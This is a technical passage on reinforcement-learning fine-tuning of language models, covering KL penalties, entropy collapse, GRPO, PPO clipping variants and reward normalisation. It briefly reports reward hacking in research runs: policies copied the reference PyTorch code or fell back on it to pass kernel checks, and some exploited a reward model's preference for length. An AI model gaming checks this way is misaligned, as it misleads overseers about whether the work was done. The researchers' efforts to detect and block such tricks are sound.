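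Here R is the score on validation problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. R rises as H falls, reaching its maximum of b − a when H is 0.

With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a policy scores 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 0.48 at 0.1 nats. Its ceiling is 0.50, so by 0.1 nats it has made 87% of its possible gain, and further training will add very little.

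Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. When the tokens with high advantages are mostly ones that are already likely under the policy, each update makes them likelier still, and entropy drops. They propose restraining the updates only for the small share of tokens that contribute most to this covariance. The curve describes runs in which nothing interferes with entropy, so a method that keeps entropy up can in principle take a run past the curve's ceiling.

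#### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a group in which every response earns the same reward has no task signal. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is all right or all wrong is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 32 with no signal |
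|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | Almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

Many groups are lost both on prompts that are too hard and on prompts that have become too easy. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured both losses in *TMAX*, while training models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They used groups of 32 responses, discarded every group with equal rewards and kept sampling until they had eight usable groups for each step. On their own tasks, every response failed in about five to seven groups per batch. On an older and much easier set of tasks, groups in which every response succeeded became so common that by the end of training each step needed seven times the minimum number of responses.

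Discarding these groups keeps the batch full, but the policy learns nothing from their prompts. Larger groups, partial credit and a better mix of task difficulty all give more groups a learning signal. In an early experiment with a smaller model, Baronio and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks quickly led to a plateau.

A KL penalty makes groups with equal task rewards worse if the program keeps them. If the penalty is in the loss, its gradient still pulls the policy back towards the reference model when there is no task signal. If the penalty is in the reward, only the penalties differ within such a group. If the program also divides by the group's standard deviation, β cancels, so a smaller β does not weaken the pull towards the reference model.

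*RAGEN-2* describes a related failure in models that act over several turns. When rewards for the same prompt hardly vary, the task gradient becomes weak and regularisation dominates, which pushes the policy towards writing the same boilerplate whatever the input. Entropy can remain stable while this happens, because it measures variety among responses to the same prompt, not whether responses depend on the prompt. A measure of how well responses could be matched to their prompts predicted final performance much better than entropy did.

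#### Telling the causes apart

Reward is flat in all three cases, so the difference has to come from other measurements.

| Cause of the plateau | KL from the reference model | Entropy | Groups with equal rewards | Effect of lowering β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high | Low and flat | Close to the reference model's | No unusual number | KL and reward rise |
| Exhausted entropy | Often well above 0 | Near 0 | Common, because the responses are alike | Little change |
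| Prompts too hard or too easy | Varies | Can still be high | Most groups | Little change if the program discards these groups |

The last column gives the most direct test. Researchers can restart two copies of the run from the same checkpoint, cut β to a tenth of its value in one, and compare them after a few dozen steps. If the copy with the lower β drifts further and gets a higher reward, the penalty was limiting the reward. With a learned reward model, a higher reward does not show that the responses are better, so people or an independent judge also need to compare the two copies' responses.

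A β of 0.001 looks too small to have caused the plateau in *Kevin*, and only a run with β set to 0 revealed its effect. In this case, testing the coefficient was more informative than comparing it with the values in the table.

### Lowering β or moving the reference

If β is the cause, the simplest remedy is to lower it, but this reduces protection throughout the run, including on prompts where the policy already does well. Another option is to reset the reference model to a recent policy, which keeps each stage of training close to that policy.

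In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic problems. They found that as training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, making updates to the policy smaller and smaller. From time to time, they reset the reference and restarted the optimiser's running averages, which allowed the policy to improve again under the same β.

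In the table of success rates, a problem that the reference model solves 0.1% of the time has an optimal success rate of only 0.7% at β = 0.5. If training reaches that optimum and the trained policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is 5%. Repeating this raises the optimum to 29% in the third round and 75% in the fourth. In practice, a run that samples only a few answers per prompt may never find the first correct one.

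Liu, Diao and colleagues kept the KL penalty when others were removing it. They argued that the case for removal came mostly from runs that began with a raw pretrained model, while theirs began with a model that could already reason well. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' account that a penalty is most useful when there is a capable model to preserve. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes that policy's faults part of the new reference. If the policy has begun to exploit a reward model, later penalties will keep it close to that behavior, so a reset is safer after an independent check of quality.

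### Recipes with β at zero

The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes mentioned earlier have no KL penalty to adjust. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 also omit the reference model, which saves memory and a forward pass over every response.

Ivison and colleagues also set β to 0. Their recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Lambert, a co-author, says that in the team's measurements a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that they preferred the higher reward. He does not give the size of either effect.

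The choice makes more sense in light of what was causing the collapses. Runs often broke down after about 300 steps, and Ivison and colleagues made three changes that helped:

- They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The program that generates responses and the program that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and greater precision sharply reduced the largest differences.
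- They increased the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch the same.
- They made the simulated computers in which the model works more reliable. This alone could decide whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000.

None of these faults has much to do with distance from the starting model, so a KL penalty could only reduce their effects. Lambert adds that instability grew when a task took more than ten turns and was absent below five. The number of turns doesn't fully explain the instability, because the *Kevin* runs degenerated with only four, though each turn contained thousands of tokens of reasoning.

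Results differ on how much a penalty stabilises runs with verifiable rewards. It made no difference to stability in *Kevin*, which made only two updates on each batch. It helped somewhat in *TMAX*, which allowed samples to be up to four steps old, and was necessary in the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues, which used asynchrony levels of 5 to 20. Part of the difference may be that a penalty matters more when the samples are older, but the three studies also differ in models, tasks and algorithms.

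Without a penalty, the quality of the automatic check matters more. Ivison and colleagues used another language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to inspect their 14,601 original tasks. It classified 76% as having checks too weak to confirm that the work was complete, and another 11% as giving away the answer. After they repaired the faulty tasks and removed those they could not fix, the same recipe scored 65.6% instead of 59.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks. Baronio and colleagues also had to block several tricks. Their policies copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Both projects made their checks stricter, which removes the reward for cheating, while a penalty would only have reduced it.

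### Whether training stays close to the start by itself

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning needs no explicit penalty because it tends to stay near its starting point. A new task usually has many solutions. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the solutions in its training examples, which may be far from anything the model would have written. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already samples, so it tends to find a solution nearby.

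Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) call this principle *RL's Razor*. Lambert summarises their two main results. First, how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities closely tracks its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). Second, the whole advantage of reinforcement learning comes from training on the model's own samples, and also learning from bad responses made no discernible difference.

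He also cites a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that switched the directions from compass points to left and right after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. In a GRPO run that Lambert chose, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and β at 0, the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward climbed over about a million responses.

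A simple calculation shows why an automatic check suits this argument. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, the nearest policy that always solves it is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, and its KL divergence from the start is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

This minimum is 0.7 nats for a problem the model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Once every sampled answer is correct, all the advantages are 0 and the reward no longer changes the policy, so the drift has a natural stopping point. A real run can drift further than the minimum, for example by settling on one of several correct answers.

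A learned reward model provides no such stopping point. It gives almost every response a slightly different score, so there is nearly always something left to reinforce. If the scores follow a normal distribution under the starting model, raising the average by g standard deviations requires at least g²/2 nats:

| Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Minimum KL from the start, in nats |
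|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 |

Reaching a higher score always requires moving a little further from the initial policy, which fits the fact that KL kept growing in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty.

Staying close to the starting model is also a weaker guarantee when the reward is wrong. *RL's Razor* concerns the abilities a model keeps while it learns a task with a correct reward. If padding or invented detail earns a high score, the nearest high-scoring policy may be one that pads or invents, because the starting model often produces some such responses already. The small puzzle experiment described earlier covered both cases. Both runs trained on the policy's own samples with β at 0, but only the one with the learned reward model fell below its baseline.

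## The PPO clip threshold

When β is 0, the clip is often the only explicit limit on how far the policy moves, and it applies only within a batch. If the clip threshold ε is too loose, or the program reuses each batch too often, abrupt updates can make the run collapse. If ε is too tight, the policy learns slowly. The same value can also be too tight for rare tokens and too loose for common ones, so several recent methods modify or replace the clip.

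### The clipped objective

With w as the ratio of a sampled token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the sampling policy, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(w\,\hat A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where Â is the token's advantage. The clip function leaves w alone inside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces any value outside it with the nearer edge.

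Suppose ε is 0.2, a token has an advantage of 1, and its ratio has reached 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. The minimum stays at 1.2 if the ratio rises further, so the token's gradient is 0. If the ratio has fallen to 0.5 instead, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the token's probability. With a negative advantage, the gradient is 0 when the ratio is below 0.8, and it still lowers the token's probability when the ratio is above 1.2.

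| | Ratio above 1.2 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | No gradient | Gradient raises the probability |
| Negative advantage | Gradient lowers the probability | No gradient |

PPO therefore stops encouraging a change once it has gone far enough in the direction the advantage favours, but it never blocks a correction in the opposite direction. GRPO calculates the advantage differently, but *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it keeps the same one-sided rule.

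### When the clip has an effect

At the first update on a fresh batch, the policy is identical to the sampling policy, so every ratio is 1 and ε has no effect. The clip starts to matter when a program splits the batch into minibatches and updates after each one, goes through the batch several times, or trains on samples from an older version of the policy.

Recipes differ greatly in how many updates they make per batch. The InstructGPT run made eight. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and trained on minibatches of 512 responses, making 16 updates per batch. The same ε can therefore cause frequent clipping in one recipe and hardly any in another. Software libraries also differ. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, TRL repeats passes over a batch but does not split it into minibatches, while verl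 does both. Settings that cause clipping in verl may therefore cause none in TRL.

The clip also does not keep the ratio inside the band. PPO removes a token's gradient only after the ratio has left the band, and one large step can move the ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. A token with a positive advantage then has no gradient of its own to bring the ratio back, and updates from other tokens can push it further out because all tokens share the same network weights. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) add in *CPGD* that momentum in optimisers such as Adam keeps moving the weights in their recent direction after the gradient is gone.

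### Large ratios in bad responses

A token in a bad response may have become more likely since the policy sampled it, perhaps because good responses in earlier minibatches contained it too. PPO should lower its probability, and it does not clip the gradient. But the size of the push depends on the ratio:

$$\nabla(w\,\hat A) = w\,\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$$

If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.02, its contribution to the gradient is 20 times as large as it would be if it had been sampled from the current policy. A few such tokens can dominate the gradient of a minibatch.

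Dual clipping adds a second limit for tokens with a negative advantage:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(w\,\hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),\; c\,\hat A\Big)$$

where c is a constant above 1. At c = 3, the gradient disappears once the token is more than three times as likely as when the policy sampled it.

Liu, Meng and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, using a verifiable reward and no penalty for drift from the reference model. They generated eight responses per prompt, used batches of 128, and made one pass over each batch. The table shows the result for each method. REINFORCE++ is another method without a critic.

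| Method | Clip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ | Standard | Collapsed partway through |
| GRPO | None | Collapsed partway through |
| GRPO | Dual, with c = 3 | Stable |
| GRPO with a KL penalty for distance from the sampling policy | Standard | Stable |
| Policy gradient without the ratio | None | Ratios stable, but responses shrank to almost nothing |
| CPGD | Applied to the logarithm of the ratio | Stable |

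CPGD, the paper's proposed method, replaces w with log w, so the ratio no longer multiplies the gradient. It also penalises distance from the sampling policy. Capping large ratios, penalising the drift that produces them, and taking the ratio out of the gradient all stabilised training. This supports the view that extreme ratios caused the collapses, although the test covered only one model and one dataset.

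The clip seems to matter even though PPO clipped only about 1% of the ratios in these runs. The runs without the ratio or a clip failed in a different way. Their policies learned to write little more than the marker that opens the reasoning section, which was enough to earn the reward for correct format. Runs that used the same objective with a clip did not fail this way.

Dual clipping removes the gradient from the tokens whose probability has grown most in bad responses, but the policy may need to unlearn these tokens. Liu, Meng and colleagues warn that it can lead to frequent updates with no gradient and to poor learning from bad responses.

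### Rare tokens and DAPO's higher upper threshold

The width of the band is proportional to a token's starting probability. At ε = 0.2, if a good token starts at a probability of 0.01, raising it beyond 0.012 no longer improves the objective. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which has no effect because no probability can exceed 1. The same is true for every token that starts above about 0.83.

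Within one batch, a common token can become almost certain, while the objective stops rewarding increases in a rare token's probability beyond 0.002. Suppose the rare token begins a better way of solving a problem. If its probability rises by the permitted factor in every batch, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 22 batches at ε = 0.2 and 81 at ε = 0.05. In practice it takes longer, because many batches won't contain the token. Meanwhile, the policy grows more certain of the tokens it already prefers, and it may stop sampling the rare token before learning from it. The clip can therefore contribute to the loss of entropy that makes some runs stagnate.

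Yu and colleagues saw this problem with ordinary GRPO. Entropy fell quickly, and some groups of responses became nearly identical. The tokens whose probabilities were held down by PPO's upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Their remedy, Clip-Higher, sets the lower and upper limits separately, with ε_low at 0.2 and ε_high at 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch, and needs 16 batches instead of 22 to reach 0.5. They left ε_low unchanged because a larger value would let PPO push the probabilities of rare tokens down to 0.

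DAPO trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B model on 17,000 mathematics problems with the KL coefficient β set to 0. With the higher clip threshold, entropy no longer collapsed, and in later runs a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. DAPO also added its changes to GRPO one at a time and tested each version on the 2024 AIME competition, averaging the scores over 32 attempts.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
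|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Higher upper threshold | 38% |
| + Gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + Equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
| + Discarding groups with equal rewards | 50% |

The higher threshold added 2 points, far less than discarding groups with equal rewards did. Each change came on top of the earlier ones, so the table does not show how much the higher threshold would add alone or as the last change. The entropy curves are stronger evidence for the higher threshold than the scores are.

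Other groups confirm the effect on entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for very long runs, adopted the higher threshold and found that it helped retain entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several bands. Raising the upper edge prevented entropy collapse, and lowering the bottom edge worsened it, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. But a narrower band and no clipping both kept more entropy than the default band, so entropy seems to depend more on the balance between the two edges than on the band's width. Entropy still fell somewhat without clipping, so clipping cannot be the only cause of the decline.

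Higher entropy does not guarantee faster learning. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on the DAPO problems and removed one or both clip limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the sampling policy. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did not speed up learning significantly. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both worked best. Learning sped up mainly because rare tokens in bad responses could become even rarer, and removing the upper limit as well apparently kept this from collapsing entropy.

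There is still little guidance on choosing the two thresholds. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that a higher upper limit slows the fall in entropy in models that have already had alignment training, but pointed out that nobody had explained when to use it or how high to set it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that adjust the thresholds.

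### Batch reuse and conflicting results on ε

Zheng and colleagues varied the clip threshold in their dialogue runs and found that it had little effect. No value gave the stability that a KL penalty did. Their runs were quite different from the ones that collapsed above, which may explain the apparent contradiction. They sampled 128 responses per batch and trained on minibatches of 32, or four updates per pass, at a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Few ratios would have left the clip band under these conditions, so changing its width could not have changed the runs much. The main failure in those runs was also a slow drift over many batches, which the clip does not limit at any ε.

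*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* tested the clip much harder, by varying how many passes each run made over a batch. The researchers trained 80 models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, normally with β at 0. For the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO was stable at four passes. The two smaller models collapsed at eight passes, and the largest collapsed at 16.

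Splitting a batch into minibatches was less harmful than making repeated passes over it. With one pass, using up to eight minibatches did not cause collapse. One pass over eight minibatches and eight passes over an unsplit batch both involve eight updates before new samples arrive, so the age of the samples cannot fully explain the difference. Training repeatedly on the same responses appears to be harmful in itself. The two effects also add up, since at four passes, splitting the batch further could make an otherwise stable run collapse.

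The paper proposes replacing the clip with a quadratic penalty, a method it calls CFPO:

$$w\,\hat A \;-\; \frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}\,(w-1)^2$$

This objective is highest at w = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at w = 1 − ε for a negative one. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, the slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, 0 at 1.2 and −1.5 at 1.5. CFPO thus slows a change before it reaches the edge of the band and reverses one that has gone past it, while the clip does neither.

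CFPO learned more slowly at first but reached similar rewards. It delayed collapse but did not always prevent it. At 16 passes, the 3-billion-parameter model was stable, but the other two broke down. CFPO also scored lower than GRPO on GSM8K with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, which more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language. The formula also has a weakness when ratios are large in bad responses. At a ratio of 3 and an advantage of −1, its slope is −11, compared with −1 for PPO. CFPO therefore depends on keeping ratios from growing that large.

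A second experiment used a learned reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO, first with the standard clip and then with CFPO's penalty, leaving the training library's other settings unchanged. The version of AlpacaEval used corrects for response length, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact format instructions.

| Method | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Average of six general tests |
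|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clip | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clip, β = 0 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, β = 0 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

With the clip, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but with CFPO their length stayed stable. The growth suggests that the policy was exploiting a preference for length. Replacing the clip also preserved more of the model's general abilities than the default KL penalty did. A stronger KL penalty might have done better, and CFPO moves the policy more slowly, so part of its advantage may come from the policy having drifted less by the end of the run.

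This result and that of Zheng and colleagues can both be right, because they moved the band's edges, while CFPO changes the objective for every token whose probability changes, including those well inside the band.

### Limiting the change in probability

Theory suggests limiting the change in the whole next-token distribution, and one measure of that change is the total variation divergence. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in every token's probability, so it equals the total probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It also has a direct link to PPO's ratio:

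$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a) - \pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(a)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{samp}}}\big[\,|w-1|\,\big]$$

where π_samp is the sampling policy. PPO checks |w − 1| for the one token that it happened to sample. Qi and colleagues describe this as a noisy estimate of the divergence from a single sample, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) links that noise to clipping too early and to a loss of exploration.

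The estimate can be wrong in both directions. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, far outside the band, but less than 1% of the probability has moved. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808. PPO does not clip it at ε = 0.2, although 19% of the probability has moved.

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). Like PPO, it blocks only updates that would take a token further from the sampling policy, but it does so when the divergence exceeds a threshold δ, regardless of the ratio. Calculating the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π(a) − π_samp(a)|. The table compares the range this allows, at an illustrative δ of 0.1, with the standard clip's range.

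| Probability under the sampling policy | Clip, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |

DPPO is looser than PPO's clip for rare tokens and stricter about lowering the probability of common ones. Its simple version can miss probability changes among tokens the policy did not sample, but a version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

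Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO using DAPO's higher upper threshold, and with CISPO, which limits the ratio's weight in the gradient but never blocks an update. They trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations. DPPO learned faster and stayed stable in all five, while each of the other methods collapsed or became unstable in at least one. In two further experiments with a learned reward model, DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO. A higher reward alone does not show that responses are better, but one of the resulting models also won 80.9% of its comparisons on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

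*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* criticizes DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position in a response.

### When generation and training software disagree

In Ivison and colleagues' command-line runs, reducing the mismatch in token probabilities between the generation and training programs helped to prevent collapse. Rounding and small differences in implementation cause such mismatches even when the weights are identical, so the ratio differs from 1 on the first update. Qi and colleagues measured this for a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio varied widely for rare tokens, while the total variation divergence was much steadier. A clip based on the ratio can therefore block updates to rare tokens because of rounding alone.

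To see how such differences lead to collapse, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should reach almost 100%. With no limit on the ratio, the mismatch between the programs grew during training until performance collapsed, despite a very low learning rate. DPPO kept the mismatch small and reached nearly perfect scores.

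The choice of probabilities used in the limit also mattered. Many programs recalculate the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training software and use those to measure the ratio. This hides the mismatch, because the ratio starts at exactly 1 again. A PPO variant that did this collapsed, and so did DPPO when Qi and colleagues added the recalculation and changed nothing else. Using the probabilities recorded during generation avoided the collapse, and skipping the recalculation can cut training compute by about 25%.

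They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the run that had no limit. Blocking updates to tokens in bad responses was enough, if the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Qi and colleagues suggest that severely penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability damages what the model has learned.

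This test shows that some limit is needed, but it is not evidence that DPPO works better than the standard clip. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so a clip at ε = 0.2 would block the same updates if it used the recorded probabilities.

The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Liu, Meng and colleagues. Both groups trace collapse to bad responses, but Liu, Meng and colleagues attribute it to tokens that have become much more likely, and Qi and colleagues to tokens that have become much less likely. Capping large ratios stabilised training in the first study but hastened collapse in the second. The caps differed, however. Dual clipping, used in the first study, removes the gradient for some tokens in bad responses, while the cap in the second only limits the gradient's size and also applies to good responses. The models and tasks also differed,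 and extreme updates may cause collapse in more than one way.

### Long runs with tools

Mismatch is a bigger problem when a model works through many rounds of tool use. *RTPO* (2026) describes one cause. To save computation, the generating program often shortens or summarises earlier rounds, while the training program calculates probabilities from the full history. The two probabilities then depend on different text, so the ratio is wrong even if the arithmetic is exact. Adjusting ε cannot correct this, because ε only sets the width of the clipping range around 1.

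Small differences also accumulate. If every token's ratio is 0.99, well inside any usual clip range, a 1,000-token text is about 23,000 times less likely under the current policy than under the sampling policy. No clip has taken effect, yet the later tokens come from situations that the current policy would rarely reach. Tool use makes this worse, since a different command early on can change everything the tools return afterwards.

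The theory behind these limits points the same way. Qi and colleagues prove that PPO's estimate of an update's benefit can be too high by at most

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward, T the maximum response length, and D_max the largest total variation divergence at any position. To keep the same guarantee for responses ten times as long, the limit per token has to be about ten times tighter. The bound is too pessimistic to set ε or δ directly. With a maximum reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the possible error at 1,000 tokens is about 200, far more than the reward can change.

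DPPO's main tests used mathematics problems, so they give only indirect evidence about long runs with tools. DPPO also doesn't solve the accumulation problem, because it too checks one token at a time. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) instead calculates a ratio for each turn. It attributes PPO's instability on old samples partly to adjusting single tokens when the task proceeds in turns, and partly to noise that builds up from samples with unreliable advantages.

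## Choosing the settings and monitoring a run

A value of β or ε that works in one run can fail in the next if the learning rate, batch size, reward scale or run length has changed. Teams therefore have to tune these settings together and need a measure other than the training reward to judge the results.

### How the settings interact

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Most runs use Adam or one of its variants, which divide each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and only slightly on the size of the rewards. PPO implementations also usually rescale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty is part of the reward, a higher β therefore changes the direction of the steps, by giving the penalty more weight relative to the reward model's score, without making them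 smaller.

The number of updates varies greatly between recipes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's recipe for reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, which includes an RLHF stage with GRPO.

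| | Huang and colleagues | Wang, Lee and colleagues, RLHF stage |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the run | 1,000,000 | About 819,000 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| Updates in the run | About 7,800 | About 800 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling linearly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two runs used a similar number of responses, but the first made almost ten times as many updates. The sum of the learning rates over all updates roughly indicates how far the weights can move. It is about 0.012 for the first run and 0.0016 for the second, assuming the second run's learning rate stayed constant. The smaller sum is probably one reason the second recipe normally works without a KL penalty.

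Tuning one setting while holding the others fixed can be misleading. Suppose a team tries several values of β at a learning rate that is too high. Every run with a small β collapses, so the team chooses a large one and gets a policy that barely improves. At a third of the learning rate, the small β might have been stable. So the collapses that Lin and colleagues saw below β = 0.05 don't establish a general lower limit for β.

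Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise in the gradient, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of responses in the batch. If the total number of responses in the run stays the same, it also cuts the number of updates to a quarter, so the policy drifts less. A team that sees a lower KL after enlarging the batch may credit the cleaner gradient when the cause is the smaller number of updates.

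Extra passes over a batch add updates and also make ε matter, since the clip has no effect on the first update after sampling. Run length matters most when the penalty is weak. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, KL grew with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run would quadruple its KL. A short run that stays healthy at a small β is therefore weak evidence that a long one will.

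### Reward normalisation

Many programs rescale the reward model's score r before using it:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here m is usually a mean and s a standard deviation. If the program subtracts the KL penalty after this step, each nat of drift lowers the reward by sβ points on the original scale.

Without rescaling, the effective strength of a given β depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, whose scores on the validation data had standard deviations of about 1.36 and 1.91. They used a β of 0.05 with both, so relative to the spread of scores, the penalty was about 40% stronger for the smaller model.

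Recalculating s, the standard deviation of the reward scores, during training changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the policy's responses become more alike, s might fall from 2 to 0.5. With β fixed at 0.05, the penalty per nat would then fall from 0.1 points to 0.025. Measuring s once, on responses from the reference model, avoids this. Subtracting the penalty from the score before rescaling the total also keeps their relative weights the same.

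The shift m has no effect on the optimal policy unless some responses receive a fixed score. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human summaries averaged 0. They gave a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end-of-text token, because the reward model had learned to score responses only at that token. They call this the "EOS trick" and say that it also discourages long summaries. But −1 is a penalty only if ordinary responses score higher. In two of their examples, the largest reward model gave summaries from the supervised 1-billion-parameter model −3.4 and −4.0, so a response without the token would have scored higher than either.

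Wang, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by giving any answer that mixes languages the lowest score in the batch minus 10. This has a side effect in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group. If seven ordinary answers score 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3, and an eighth gets −10 for mixing languages, the standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 3.9. The differences between the seven ordinary answers' advantages then shrink to about a quarter of their size.

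Rescaling can also change response length. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which Ziegler and colleagues had used. Their function subtracts the mean of the rewards in a minibatch, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. With whitening, summaries were shorter and the judge preferred them less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it.

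The function's arithmetic suggests a cause. If a 50-token summary receives 2 points at its last token and 0 at the others, the mean reward per token is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening then turns each 0 into about −0.14, so each additional token lowers the total reward by about 0.04 points on the original scale, or 0.4 points for ten tokens. Whitening of this kind therefore acts as a length penalty when the average reward is positive.

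### Published settings

The table lists settings from six recipes. The first five show where today's defaults came from and are not recommendations. The values for Stiennon and colleagues come from Huang and colleagues, who kept the original PPO setup except for the learning rate.

| Recipe | β | Place of the penalty | ε | Updates and learning rate | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target KL | Reward | Standard clip | Two million responses per run | Whitened in each minibatch |
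| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (history) | 0.05 | Reward | 0.2 | Four passes over batches of 512; learning rate chosen by a sweep | Human summaries average 0 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | 0.02 | Reward | 0.2 | One pass in eight minibatches of 64 | Human demonstrations average 0 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (history) | 0.001 | Reward | Standard clip | Learning rate halved every 100,000 responses in later runs | Raw score |
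| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 (history) | 0.05 | Reward | Several values, with little effect | Batches of 128 in minibatches of 32; 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Normalised with a running mean and deviation, then clipped |
| Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025 (current) | 0, or 0.001 if a run collapses early | Loss, if used | No effect | One update per batch; 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Normalised within each group |

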